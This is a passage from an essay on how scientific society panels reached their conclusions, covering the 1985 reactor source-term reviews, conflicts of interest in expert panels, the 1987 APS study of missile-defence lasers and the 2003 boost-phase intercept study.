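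Other accidents would bypass the containment. In some reactors, part of the emergency cooling system runs outside the building in pipes built for low pressure. A valve separates those pipes from the reactor's high-pressure water. If the valve fails, the pipe can burst and release radioactive material directly outdoors. Somebody might also leave a door or valve open. Stratton pointed to the Stone and Webster calculations, in which an opening of about one square foot released much less radioactive material than analysts had predicted ten years earlier. Steve Sholly of the Union of Concerned Scientists thought the APS group had been too mild. He wanted more emphasis on burst steam generator tubes, which can also let radioactive material bypass the containment, because tubes had already failed in working reactors.

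The APS group feared that particles that had settled inside the building could become airborne again late in an accident, so even a delayed failure might release a lot of them. IDCOR's directors also disputed this, since IDCOR had found that it was not a problem.

The panels also differed over how far to trust the computer codes. The ANS committee thought that knowledgeable analysts could calculate source terms with high confidence, while the APS group wanted the codes published and compared with one another. The APS group had the better case on this point, because Levi's article shows test comparisons in which different users ran the same code on the same problem and got markedly different answers.

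### What the regulator did

In March 1985 the NRC's staff told its commissioners to be cautious about changing the rules. One senior official, Robert Bernero, thought that a new analysis might shrink the ten-mile zone to five or six miles. Nunzio Palladino, the chairman, wanted a sound scientific basis first, and the NRC took the same position in a letter that April. *Scientists Debate Nuclear Source Terms*, a summary of the debate, credits the APS findings with showing the NRC that it should not cut every source term yet. That is plausible, but several NRC officials told Levi that the agency was already moving away from a single source term.

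NRC's *Reassessment of the technical bases for estimating source terms* (1986) recommended the new methods as a significant improvement on WASH-1400. The agency's standing committee of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, was less impressed. In *ACRS Comments on NUREG-0956* (1986), it complained that the report said little about its results except that one could not generalise from them. It also noted that users of the computer codes had to make many decisions that strongly affected the answer, and found it "remarkable" that nobody had made a serious effort to model the accident at Three Mile Island.

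The formal revision took until 1995, when *Accident Source Terms for Light-Water Nuclear Power Plants* (Soffer, Burson and colleagues, 1995) replaced the old assumptions for future reactors and let owners of existing ones apply to use the new figures. The ten-mile zone is still the standard for large American reactors, and Shoreham closed without operating commercially.

### Who was right?

The 1995 figures cannot settle the argument, because they describe what enters the containment, and the panels had disagreed mainly about what escapes from it. They do show that more realistic estimates can be larger. For pressurised-water reactors, the most common type in the United States, the estimated share of the core's iodine entering the containment rose from 50 percent in the old rules to 75 percent, although the new estimate spread the release over many hours. Nearly all of the iodine was in the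 less volatile form that the three panels had expected. The new estimate for lanthanum was about half a percent of the core's supply, most of it entering the containment after the melt reached the concrete. If a fifth of that lanthanum escaped, it would be enough to give the dose in the APS group's comparison.

Later work on releases to the environment was more favourable to the ANS. The NRC's 2012 *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses* modelled severe accidents at Peach Bottom and Surry, the two plants that WASH-1400 had used. The releases were slower and far smaller than in the agency's earlier studies, and the risk of early deaths was close to zero. At Surry, though, the largest release came from a burst low-pressure pipe outside the containment, one of the exceptions the APS group had listed.

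At Fukushima in 2011, three cores melted and their containments leaked. The United Nations committee on radiation estimated in 2013 that about 2 to 8 percent of the reactors' iodine-131 and 1 to 3 percent of their caesium-137 reached the air. WASH-1400 had put the caesium release at 40 to 50 percent in its worst cases for that type of reactor, so reducing that estimate more than tenfold looks about right. Very little of the least volatile material escaped, even though molten fuel had eroded concrete. The nuclear engineers therefore did better on the size of a typical release than the physicists' caution would suggest. But three accidents at one site, all in similar reactors, are weak evidence about bypass accidents elsewhere.

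### Interest, discipline or charge?

The two societies' main conclusions are compatible, and the evidence since then suggests that both are true. The ANS committee said that source terms would in general be much lower, while the APS group denied that every accident in every reactor would release only a small fraction of the core's radioactive material. They still disagreed about whether the uncertain cases were important enough to delay a general cut.

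Financial interest is the obvious explanation for that. The industry paid for IDCOR, many ANS members worked in the industry, and both panels reached conclusions that would save it money. But the APS group also had a sponsor, and its chair liked nuclear power, so any bias he had probably ran against the group's conclusion. The APS group also recommended more research at length, and a cynic could say that research scientists tend to do that.

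The panelists' disciplines may also have mattered. Engineers have to settle on a number and build something, so they allow for uncertainty with a safety margin. The ANS committee argued similarly that most of the analyses were already pessimistic, so better data would generally lower the estimates further. A physicist reviewing a theory is more likely to look for a case where it fails.

The questions the panels were asked probably explain at least as much. The ANS committee had to compare new estimates with old ones, which naturally leads to a ratio. Wilson's group had to say whether the scientific basis was adequate, and a list of gaps is a natural way to answer that. (The wording of its charge is uncertain. The summary of the American Physical Society's *Radionuclide release from severe accidents at nuclear power plants* has "correct use" of the codes, while Levi's article has "current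 use".) The group did not calculate how likely each accident was, so it could warn about an accident sequence without saying whether it would happen once in a thousand years or once in a billion.

Many members of the 1986 safeguards committee had spent their careers in nuclear engineering, but the committee's job, like that of Wilson's group, was to find fault with an analysis. It also stressed the uncertainties and the influence of whoever ran the code. This is weak evidence that the task a panel is given explains its conclusions, because the committee was reviewing a different document and met six weeks after the Chernobyl disaster.

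There were only three panels and at least three possible causes, so nobody can separate the effects of those causes. The industry-linked panels also had the charges most likely to produce a large reduction. A proper test would give the same charge to several panels with different members, and different charges to similar panels. The case shows that competent experts can read the same evidence, agree on most of the details and still give the public very different headline conclusions.

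### What larger samples show

Medicine has enough studies for researchers to look for a pattern. The closest parallel to 1984 is Barnes and Bero's *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), which compared 106 reviews. Of the 31 reviews whose authors had links to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The quality of the reviews did not explain the difference.

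Drug trials show a smaller effect. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) pooled 75 papers and found that company-funded studies reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than others. The company-funded trials were no worse by the usual checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. A review committee that only looked for errors in the methods might miss the bias, which can enter through the choice of question or comparison. Companies may also sponsor trials of drugs they have good reason to expect to work, so some of the difference could be due to the drugs rather than bias.

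The best evidence on panels comes from the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Pham-Kanter examined the votes of nearly 1,400 members over 15 years. Members with no financial ties voted in favor of the drug's maker about 52 percent of the time, while members whose only ties were to that company did so about 63 percent of the time. Members with ties to several competing companies did not show this tendency. This last result is mildly encouraging for AI, where many experts have worked for a developer. But these are correlations, and companies may seek out experts who already like their products.

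Panel members' professions affect their judgments even when nobody is paying. Hutchings and Raine (2006) reviewed research on medical consensus panels and found that doctors tend to favour the treatments they provide. This supports the APS practice of including people from several disciplines on a panel.

These studies don't show that a panel with a stake in the result will be wrong in a given case. The industry's 1984 panel had the clearest motive to find lower source terms, and for most accidents source terms do seem to be lower. A sponsor's interest is a reason to check the work more carefully, and the APS group was useful partly because it did that checking.

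### The psychologists and the Pentagon

An organization with a stake in the answer can influence a society's panel without funding it. After the attacks of September 2001, psychologists advised American interrogators at Guantánamo Bay and elsewhere. In 2005 the American Psychological Association convened a task force on whether this was ethical. The members met for three days and concluded that psychologists could take part, within limits. Six of the nine voting members worked for, or had close ties to, the military or the intelligence agencies. The published report did not name the members.

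The association denied for years that it had coordinated its policy with the government. In 2014, after a journalist published emails suggesting that it had, the board hired David Hoffman, a lawyer and former federal prosecutor, to investigate. His team's *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture* (2015) concluded that the association's ethics director and other officials had colluded with Defense Department officials to keep the guidelines from restricting psychologists more than the department's own rules already did. Hoffman found that the main motive was to please the department, which employed many psychologists and funded their research. He did not find that the association's officials knew of an abusive interrogation programme, but he thought they had avoided asking.

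Several of the people Hoffman criticised rejected his account. Former military psychologists argued that the department had already adopted rules against abusive interrogation by 2005, and that he had left out important ones. If so, guidelines that matched the department's rules were stricter than he suggested. The association's division for military psychology also criticised the report, saying he had presented ordinary consultation as a conspiracy. Five people named in the report, including the former ethics director, sued Hoffman, his law firm and the association for defamation in 2017.

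The objections mainly concern motive and how loose the guidelines really were. They do not change who sat on the task force, or the fact that association staff worked on the wording with people from the department whose practices were in question. The case is also an imperfect guide to technical studies, because the task force was writing ethical rules, which no later accident or experiment can test. But a society could have caught the task force's weaknesses. A public list of members and their employers, of the kind Charles Schwartz had asked the APS for in 1974, would have exposed the lopsided membership in 2005. The private drafting was harder to see, and investigators needed access to the association's emails to document it.

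## How did the 1987 study of missile-defence lasers get secret data, and how was it received?

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Pentagon created the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization to run the research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. Planners wanted to attack Soviet missiles at every stage of their flight. The best time was the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, when the rocket is still burning and carries all its warheads and decoys. After that, the Soviet Union could release half a million objects or more. Even if the defence stopped 80 percent of the rockets, it would still have to sort through about 100,000 objects.

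A weapon in orbit might have to hit a rocket thousands of kilometres away within seconds. The programme's planners therefore had great hopes for directed-energy weapons, meaning lasers and beams of atomic particles. Physicists disagreed publicly about whether these could work, and much of the evidence was secret.

The first official body to give a sceptical answer was Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which in April 1984 published a paper by Ashton Carter, a physicist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Carter, who had seen classified studies, judged a near-perfect defence too remote a prospect to base policy on. Four scientists at Los Alamos, the nuclear-weapons laboratory, wrote a rebuttal dated 6 May, which is listed in the references of Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel (1987), *Debate on APS Directed‐Energy Weapons Study*. One of the four, Gregory Canavan, still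 complained three years later that Carter's paper had treated a missile as invulnerable once its engines stopped. The head of the SDI office asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The Office of Technology Assessment had outside experts review it again and kept it in print.

### Why officials opened the files

The APS Council had commissioned its own study on 20 November 1983, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Finding Aid to the Records of the American Physical Society* (2004), and hoped the study group could see secret work. Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research, liked the idea. That December, he wrote that an impartial study by such a body "could be highly beneficial in coalescing scientific opinion" behind the president's aims, according to Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons*. By June 1985, Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, and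 the SDI office's director, Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, had also promised to cooperate.

DeLauer's letter suggests that officials expected the study to help them. SDI needed physicists, but thousands of academic scientists soon pledged to refuse its money. A respected panel that had seen the secret work and taken it seriously might have won some of them over. Even after the report came out, the SDI office thought it could be useful for "attracting technical talent".

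The choice of panel probably also helped. Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard, who had shared a Nobel Prize for his work with lasers, chaired the study group with Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories, the inventor of the carbon dioxide laser. The other members included two people from Sandia, another nuclear-weapons laboratory, and one each from the Air Force Weapons Laboratory and the US Military Academy. George Pake of Xerox chaired the review committee. Its members included Michael May and Herbert York, both former directors of the Livermore weapons laboratory; Charles Townes and Arthur Schawlow, pioneers of the laser; and Wolfgang Panofsky, who had also reviewed the 1975 reactor study.

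Most of the study group worked or consulted for organisations that SDI funded, according to CHSTM's *Benjamin Wilson (Harvard University)* (2018), a notice for a talk by a historian of the episode. Those ties would probably have biased the members in the programme's favour, or at least towards more research, which they did recommend. The study's own funding posed less of a conflict of interest than that of the reactor studies. Keyworth had offered to look for federal funds, but the study took none. Two private foundations, the Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation, gave $200,000 each, and the APS paid the rest.

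### Seven months of security review

The study group could visit government laboratories and contractors and hear about classified work, but it had to write an unclassified report. The office whose programme the group was judging therefore had to check the text before publication.

The group finished a draft in June 1986, and the review committee asked them to polish it before the censors saw it. On 25 September the group sent Abrahamson more than 800 double-spaced pages, which it believed contained no secrets. In December the SDI office replied that roughly half the report was classified. Just before Christmas the two sides went through it paragraph by paragraph. The members then rewrote the classified sections, often replacing a secret figure with their own calculation or a reference to published work.

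At the end of January 1987 an SDI official, Louis Marquet, told a physics meeting that the report would probably be out in a couple of weeks. Instead it went to lawyers and classification officers at the State Department, the Department of Energy, the three armed services and the office of the secretary of defence. The services alone took at least a month. On 21 March Patel received a version with so much removed that the study group and the review committee refused to accept it. He negotiated, and officials restored some of the missing material. The officials asked for a few last changes on 10 April, and the society released the report on 23 April, a year later than the study group had expected when it first met.

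According to Physics Today, Pake described the final deletions as "small but significant" in the review committee's letter to the Council. The main loss was detailed discussion of some of the ways an attacker might defeat the defence. Countermeasures were one of the main reasons to doubt the programme, and the public could not judge how much this loss mattered. But the cuts were tiny compared with the half of the text that the SDI office had first called secret. The members had shown that they could rebuild much of the secret material from open sources.

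Using secret data led to the delay and the cuts, but it also allowed Pake to tell the Council that no existing secret information would invalidate the study's basic conclusions. A panel without clearances could not have given that assurance, and two later APS studies of missile defence lacked it.

The security review also put a mistake into the report. The group's early draft gave the correct power of the best chemical laser. According to Physics Today (1987), the SDI office changed the number during its review, then allowed "more than 1 megawatt" after *Aviation Week* had printed the true figure. The study group corrected the relevant chapter but forgot to update the first conclusion of the executive summary, leaving in the claim that the laser had exceeded 200 kilowatts. Critics soon cited this as proof of carelessness or bias.

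### Where the missing powers of ten come from

In *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*, Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis concluded that every kind of directed-energy weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defence. They estimated that it would take a decade or more of intensive research just to learn enough for an informed decision. They also called the survival of satellites under attack "highly questionable", but they did not say that the weapons were impossible. Patel told reporters that the group could not say whether "it" would work because nobody had defined "it" or "works".

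The chemical laser, which gets its energy from a reaction between gases such as hydrogen and fluorine, was the closest to the required power. Even a perfect laser beam spreads as it travels. For a perfect mirror, evenly lit, the intensity at the centre of the distant spot is

I = P × A / (λ × R)²

Here P is the laser's power, A is the area of the mirror that aims it, λ is the wavelength of the light and R is the distance to the target. The study's requirement was about 20 megawatts. Suppose the laser has a mirror 10 metres across, with an area of about 79 square metres, and a wavelength of 2.7 millionths of a metre. Most of the programme's presentations to the group had assumed a range of about 2,000 kilometres. Then

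I = 20,000,000 × 79 / (0.0000027 × 2,000,000)² ≈ 54 million watts per square metre

That is 5.4 kilowatts on each square centimetre. In one second it delivers 5.4 kilojoules, enough to boil away about two grams of water.

Suppose that this is enough to destroy a missile, that 1,000 missiles take off together, and that ten lasers have 100 seconds to stop them. Each laser must destroy one missile a second. A 1-megawatt laser with the same mirror would need 20 seconds per missile, so it would destroy five missiles instead of 100, and a 200-kilowatt laser would destroy one.

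The mirror is a second problem. The Hubble Space Telescope, then waiting for launch, had a mirror 2.4 metres across, with about a seventeenth of the area needed. A 1-megawatt laser with a mirror that size would need nearly six minutes per missile, longer than most rockets burn. The shortfalls of about twentyfold in power and seventeenfold in mirror area multiply to about 350-fold, before any allowance for a shaking satellite, an imperfect beam or the time spent turning to the next target. The study therefore stressed that all the parts had to improve together.

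Ground-based lasers would not have to be launched into orbit, but clouds could block their beams. The study estimated that five widely separated sites would give a 99.7 percent chance of at least one clear sky, and seven would give 99.97 percent. Those figures imply that each site is unusable a little under a third of the time and that the sites' weather is independent, the same kind of assumption Rasmussen's team had made about reactor parts. The group therefore wanted the distance between sites to exceed the width of a typical weather system. It also wanted several telescopes at each site, a few kilometres apart, to deal with local cloud.

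### What the charge left out

The group's task was to study the science and technology of directed-energy weapons. It left arms control and strategic stability to others. It also did not evaluate how well the SDI office was running its research. Pake thought the group could not realistically have done that for such a broad and secret programme.

The report's omission of costs is more awkward, because the society had promised in its grant proposal to estimate them to within a factor of ten or so. The group gave no estimates because it thought it could not improve much on existing figures until someone had designed the hardware.

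The group identified the software that would run a battle as a major problem but did not analyse it. The historian Rebecca Slayton argues in *Arguments That Count* that this was a long-standing habit among American advisers on missile defence. They focused on radars and missiles because they had well-tested methods for judging them, and the risks of complex software received serious attention only after computer science had developed its own methods. The 1987 panel, which had experts on lasers and accelerators and wrote hundreds of pages on those technologies, fits her account fairly well.

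The study's most politically damaging omission was kinetic-energy weapons, which destroy a missile by crashing into it. While the panel was working, the SDI office made these its main short-term plan and limited lasers and particle beams mostly to telling warheads from decoys. Physics Today (1987) reported that in January 1987 conservatives in Congress were urging Reagan to deploy something simple by the end of the decade, because ten more years of research were "not politically sustainable". When the study came out that April, it covered weapons that the government no longer wanted to build first.

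Holmes (1987) made this complaint the day after the release in *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. He called the study "basically good physics" but said, correctly, that it could not show whether the United States could deploy a defence in the 1990s. However, a Livermore study found that the version of his preferred kinetic weapons planned for the mid-1990s would not be an effective shield against a Soviet attack, according to a press report in the archives of the Reagan Library (2025).

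### The critics' figures and the chairs' replies

The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987) praised the technical chapters as objective but called the conclusions "subjective and unduly pessimistic". It also said they were out of date because, for example, the programme had made the electron source for one kind of laser a hundred times brighter since the study group wrote its draft.

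Others were harsher. On 19 May Frederick Seitz, a former APS president who chaired SDI's science advisory committee, told House Republicans that the report was "not worthy of serious consideration". He compared the society's publication standards with those of German physics journals under the Nazis. Canavan and Lowell Wood, a physicist at Livermore, told the same meeting that the report contained errors, some of a hundredfold or more, and that all of them made defence look harder than it was. Two days later Holmes (1987), in *Scientists Uncover Serious Errors in Controversial Study on SDI*, asked the society to withdraw the report.

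Canavan and the chairs debated ten technical points in Physics Today that November (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987, *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study*). The table lists most of them, including some figures that Canavan and Wood had put forward in May.

| Subject | The critics | The chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical laser power | Tests had passed 1 megawatt, so the gap was about tenfold | The gap was twentyfold, and that design could not grow much further |
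| Laser satellites | Many small lasers in low orbits would do, firing over 1,000 km or less | Low satellites are easier to attack, and 2,000 km was the usual range in briefings |
| Shielding on missiles | It would leave a Soviet missile 30–50% of its warheads | Half as much shielding would be enough and would leave 60–70% |
| Spinning missiles | They must turn at least once a second, which would mean a redesign | That speed would raise the laser power needed |
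| Fast-burning rockets | A beam could still hit the vehicle carrying the warheads after the rocket burned out | The report was correct as written |
| Free-electron lasers | 4 megawatts each, not 1 gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) | 1 gigawatt was for a single laser on the ground; 4 megawatts was for lasers in orbit |
| Particle beams | About 30 megawatts of electricity, not 1 gigawatt | About 200 megawatts, with a range of 100 to 1,000 |
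| Routine power for satellites | Solar panels could supply the few tens of kilowatts needed at most | About 100 kilowatts, from a reactor, because solar panels are easy targets |

The chairs admitted only some ambiguous wording and a clerical error about the chemical laser. This slightly understated their changes, because they had also reworded the conclusion on particle beams and cut its figure to a fifth of the one in the executive summary.

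The largest disputed figure was for excimer lasers, which fire short, intense pulses of ultraviolet light. According to the report, a weapon would need 100 megajoules per pulse and an average power of 1 gigawatt. Wood and Canavan put the report's numbers into its formula, got 6 megawatts, and announced that the report was off by a factor of 160.

That factor comes from two assumptions. Canavan assumed that the laser had to deliver 5 kilojoules per square centimetre over a spot 10 centimetres in radius, or 1.6 megajoules in total. Since three-quarters of the energy is lost on the way, the laser would have to emit about 6 megajoules. The chairs replied that a beam bouncing off several mirrors on its way from the ground could not be focused so tightly. They expected a spot between 30 centimetres and 1 metre across, which would need at least 25 megajoules at the target and therefore 100 at the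 laser. This accounts for a factor of about 16. The remaining factor of ten comes from the number of lasers, because Canavan divided the missiles among ten lasers, while the report assumed that one laser would hit them all.

Neither assumption is an arithmetic error. The chairs had the better argument on the spot size, because Canavan had largely ignored the relay mirrors that a ground-based laser needs. Their defence would be more convincing if it had stayed the same. In June Patel had said that Canavan was using a formula meant for X-rays, but the chairs did not repeat this in November. But the best excimer laser had produced only about 10 kilojoules in a pulse, which was 600 times too weak even by Canavan's figures.

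Wood and Canavan thought it suspicious that all the errors were pessimistic. They suggested that the panel had expected missile defence to be very hard and so had not checked results that agreed with its intuition. This does happen, and any panel should worry about it. But people looking for excessive pessimism will mostly find pessimistic errors, and the most embarrassing one began with an edit by the SDI office. The chairs also said that many other scientists, some of them in the programme, found the report too optimistic.

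Wood and Canavan also attacked the review, saying that the society had not used anonymous referees or asked the SDI office for technical comments, and that at least four of the six reviewers had doubts about SDI. They also said that none of the six had ever worked on the military uses of directed energy, which was false, since Townes had studied lasers as anti-missile weapons in the early 1960s. The complaint about technical comments was fairer. The SDI office had the text for seven months and could have checked the numbers while it checked for secrets, though the society would then have had to stop it from softening the conclusions.

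Seitz had also complained that the society's journal would not publish a critique alongside the report, and Edward Teller, the physicist who had helped to inspire SDI, repeated the charge that September. Bloembergen answered in *Letters* that the critics had always been free to submit one. By then the July issue of Physics and Society (1987), an APS newsletter, had carried articles on SDI's progress by Marquet and Gerold Yonas, another leading SDI scientist.

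Even so, the critics hardly disputed the main conclusion. Wood and Canavan wrote that timescales of a decade came as "no surprise" to people in the field. Holmes complained that the panel had not supported its ten-year estimate and that SDI's scientists had been saying the same thing for years. The first complaint was partly right. Petras Avizonis, a member of the study group from the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, told a newspaper that ten years was a "tremendous" overgeneralisation and that the group had not examined timing in any detail. He also stressed that the group had found no law of physics that ruled the weapons out.

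### The Council's statement

On 24 April, a day after the study's release, the APS Council adopted its own statement, which repeated the study's main findings but went well beyond them. The Council said that even a few nuclear weapons getting through would cause unprecedented suffering, and that an effective defence was probably decades away, if it ever came. It concluded that there should be "no early commitment to the deployment of SDI components".

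Wood and Canavan pointed out that early deployment meant kinetic weapons, which the society had not studied, and argued that this cast doubt on the Council's objectivity in setting up the study. Seitz described a steady decline from honest but flawed chapters to a gloomier summary and then to a political declaration. Holmes wrote that the Council had compounded the report's errors by speaking on matters outside the study, and he accused some of the study's authors of pronouncing on when deployment could begin.

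Fourteen of the 17 people who worked on the study were unhappy too. In *The APS Council and the DEW study*, Avizonis, Bloembergen and colleagues (1987) objected to having their findings on the same page as opinions on matters that "neither we nor they studied". Richard Wilson, who had led the society's 1985 reactor study, wrote in support of them. He recalled that the NRC chairman had asked him four times whether to change the emergency planning rules. Each time, Wilson replied that his group had not considered the question in detail. He kept his own views on nuclear power to himself for another six months.

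Val Fitch, the society's president, replied that the Council had been planning a statement for more than two years but had always decided to wait for the study. He said the timing had depended on when the Pentagon cleared the report, because the Council met infrequently. He had seen only one mention of the statement in the press, and no evidence there that anyone had confused it with the study. He conceded that it might have been better for the Council not to restate the findings, and that the timing may have made mischief easier.

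Fitch was probably too relaxed about people confusing the report with the Council's opinions. SAILDART (1987), an archive of files from Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, contains a draft letter to him from late 1987. The writer had been impressed by the report's unanimity, because some of its authors worked in defence. He had thought the Council's opinions followed scientifically from the report, and was taken aback to learn that they were separate. The letter is some evidence for Primack's 1974 warning that people would doubt a society's technical work if it took political positions.

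But the study would have been attacked even if the Council had issued no statement. Holmes's first attack appeared on the day the Council met and does not mention the statement. Physics Today reported that a *Wall Street Journal* writer had complained in 1985 that physicists were talking about arms treaties and leaving "specific scientific points unanswered". Two years later, the society's study answered such points in several hundred pages. According to Physics Today (1987), the *Journal* then asked in an editorial what purpose was served by 17 physicists with other full-time jobs trying to second-guess the Pentagon.

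### Did the study change the programme?

There is little sign that the study changed the size of SDI's budget. By June 1987 both houses of Congress were determined to cut at least $2 billion from the 1988 request, and they eventually cut it by about a third. But they had also cut the 1987 request by about a third, months before the report came out. The study did give sceptical legislators a respectable source to quote, and SDI's supporters rushed to discredit it, which suggests that they thought it would matter.

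The study also did not cause the move away from lasers, which the SDI office had begun while the panel was still working. In September 1987 the Pentagon approved a first phase built around kinetic weapons, despite the Council's advice. The study may have made it harder to go back to promising lasers soon. Its clearest achievement was to publish openly a large body of information that had been secret or scattered, so that Canavan and the chairs could argue over the same equations. The SDI office said it would measure its own progress against the report.

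The study concluded that nobody could foresee a substantial directed-energy component in a missile defence before the year 2000. None existed by then, and none does now. This is only a moderately good test of the forecast, because the money and urgency disappeared when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. The forecast was also cautious. Wood and Canavan made a riskier one in 1987, when they told Congress that the chances of an effective defence within ten years, at moderate cost, were "quite reasonable".

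The Airborne Laser, a chemical laser that the Pentagon later mounted in a Boeing 747, is a better test of the physics. It was an iodine laser, a type that had reached only 5 kilowatts in 1987 and that the panel thought needed to improve at least 100,000-fold. By 2010 it was in the megawatt class, more than 100 times the 1987 level, and that February it destroyed a ballistic missile in flight. But Robert Gates, the secretary of defence, had already told Congress that it would need 20 to 30 times more power to fire from a useful distance, and the Pentagon soon cancelled it.

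## Can a panel do the job with public information alone?

The laser panel of 1987 saw secret data and then waited seven months for officials to clear its text. The APS avoided this wait in its next two studies of missile defence, released in 2003 and 2022, by using only unclassified material. The 2003 study has held up fairly well, but the society had to withdraw the 2022 study within months because of a mistake that the panel could have avoided without secret documents.

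Both studies dealt with intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry a nuclear warhead more than 5,500 kilometres. By 2000 American planners worried less about thousands of Soviet missiles than about a few from North Korea or Iran. The Pentagon's main plan was to hit the warheads in midcourse, while they coast through space. Light decoys can coast alongside them, and many experts doubted that an interceptor could tell decoys from warheads. Some of these experts wanted to hit the missile in its boost phase instead, before it could release decoys.

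### The race against burnout

In late 2000 an APS advisory committee led by Frederick Lamb noted that the public knew little about what a boost-phase defence would require, and that basic physics could answer many of the questions. *Boost-Phase Defense Against Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (Kleppner, Lamb and Mosher, 2004) describes the study that followed. Twelve physicists and engineers from universities, national laboratories, consultancies and the research institute RAND started work in July 2001, with several dozen technical consultants from the defence community. Lamb co-chaired the study with Daniel Kleppner of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

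The group did not know exactly what missiles North Korea would build or how good American sensors would become, so it mostly made assumptions that favoured the defence. It assumed that the attacker would have early-1960s technology, while the defender could use anything ready to deploy within ten years. It also ignored decoys, evasive tricks and breakdowns when it judged whether an intercept was technically feasible. This approach works well without secret information because, if a defence fails even on generous assumptions, classified details are unlikely to change the conclusion.

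The defender cannot fire as soon as the missile takes off. Satellites first have to see it above the clouds, which the group put at a height of 7 kilometres, and then track it long enough to learn roughly where it is going. That takes about 65 seconds for a missile with liquid fuel and 45 for a faster one with solid fuel. The interceptor must then arrive at least five seconds before the missile's engine would stop, because by burnout the warhead has all the speed it needs. The group assumed that the engines would burn for 240 and 170 seconds:

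liquid fuel: 240 − 65 − 5 = 170 seconds of flight

solid fuel: 170 − 45 − 5 = 120 seconds of flight

The fastest interceptor that would fit the Navy's existing launch tubes would have a top speed of about 5 kilometres per second and take about 50 seconds to reach it. If it accelerates steadily, it covers 125 kilometres in that time and 5 more in each second afterwards. It can therefore travel about 725 kilometres to reach the liquid-fuelled missile but only 475 to reach the solid-fuelled one. Its actual horizontal range would be shorter, because gravity and air resistance slow it and part of the distance is vertical.

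Geography accounts for most of that distance. The interceptor would typically meet the missile 400 to 500 kilometres from the launch site. A missile flying from North Korea to the American East Coast heads inland over China, while the interceptors have to wait at sea or in South Korea. If a commander takes 30 seconds to check that the launch is a real attack, the interceptor loses another 150 kilometres. Lamb told APS News that even the most optimistic scenarios left no time for human decisions (*APS Study Questions Feasibility of Boost-Phase Missile Defense*, 2003).

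The group also modelled an interceptor that reached 10 kilometres per second and found it would be twice as heavy as the American Minuteman III ICBM. Interceptors in orbit would avoid the problem of geography, but they move constantly, so the defence would need about 1,600 of them to keep one within reach of a single solid-fuelled missile at all times. If the Airborne Laser met its design goals, it would have a range of about 600 kilometres against liquid-fuelled missiles and 300 kilometres against solid-fuelled ones, which have tougher casings. A hit would probably leave the warhead intact, and it would land somewhere short of its target.

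### Findings without recommendations

The society released the study on 15 July 2003. The group concluded that defending the whole country against liquid-fuelled missiles from North Korea might be feasible if the interceptors were much faster than those usually proposed, but that a defence against solid-fuelled missiles was unlikely to be practical. American intelligence agencies thought that North Korea and Iran could have solid-fuelled missiles within 10 to 15 years, so the defence might be obsolete by the time it was ready.

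The group made no recommendations. The society had told it to take "no position with regard to the wisdom of deployment", according to Physics Today's *Boost Intercept Study Completed* (2003). At the press conference, a reporter asked whether the money for boost-phase defence was being wasted. Kleppner, Lamb and the study's staff director, David Mosher, all said that people could draw their own conclusions, according to Physics Today's *APS Study Points to Severe Limits on Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (2003). William Brinkman, a former APS president, added that the technical results were "fairly clear". The society had learned from 1987, when its Council issued a political statement the day after the laser study came out.

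The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency, which had been briefed privately the previous October, replied that it was studying the report, remained confident in its programme, and still saw great potential in boost-phase weapons as one layer of a larger defence. The agency named no error in the report, and its reply was mild compared with the attacks of 1987. Because the group had used no secret information, the society could publish the whole study, as *Report of the American Physical Society Study Group on Boost-Phase Intercept Systems* (2004), and anyone could check the summary against the calculations.

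### Two critics who did the sums

Michael Levi did check them in *Boost-Phase Missile Defense Debate Continues* (2004). (He worked at the Brookings Institution and is not the Levi who reported on the 1985 reactor studies.) He called the study the most in-depth public examination of the subject so far, but argued that it overstated its case.

He pointed out that the defender doesn't need to wait to learn the missile's direction. It could save 15 to 20 seconds by firing several interceptors at once, each aimed at a different possible path. At 5 kilometres per second, that equals 75 to 100 kilometres. He also thought the group had treated 7 kilometres as the height at which satellites would first detect a missile, when it had shown only that they would detect it by that height. On a clear day they might detect it sooner.

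Levi's most damaging objection was that the conclusions were more pessimistic than the analysis. Kleppner and colleagues had written that defending all 50 states against North Korea's liquid-fuelled missiles would push the limits of what is possible. But in the full study they wrote that interceptors travelling at 6.5 kilometres per second would be fast enough, and in one passage that even 5 would be enough if the defender fired immediately. For solid-fuelled missiles from North Korea, Levi found a page showing that the 10-kilometre-per-second interceptor would succeed with about 30 seconds to spare.

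Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who had worked on the first hydrogen bomb, wrote to Physics Today that boost-phase defence was feasible, though perhaps not necessary. He noted that an airborne radar at 12 kilometres has a line of sight to the ground 400 kilometres away, so it could detect a launch tens of seconds before the missile cleared the clouds. In 1999 he had proposed a 40,000-pound interceptor with a speed of 8.5 kilometres per second, stationed on converted cargo ships. In 2022 he was still annoyed that the study group had never analysed that design and that it had instead observed that interceptors would have to be faster than those "usually proposed".

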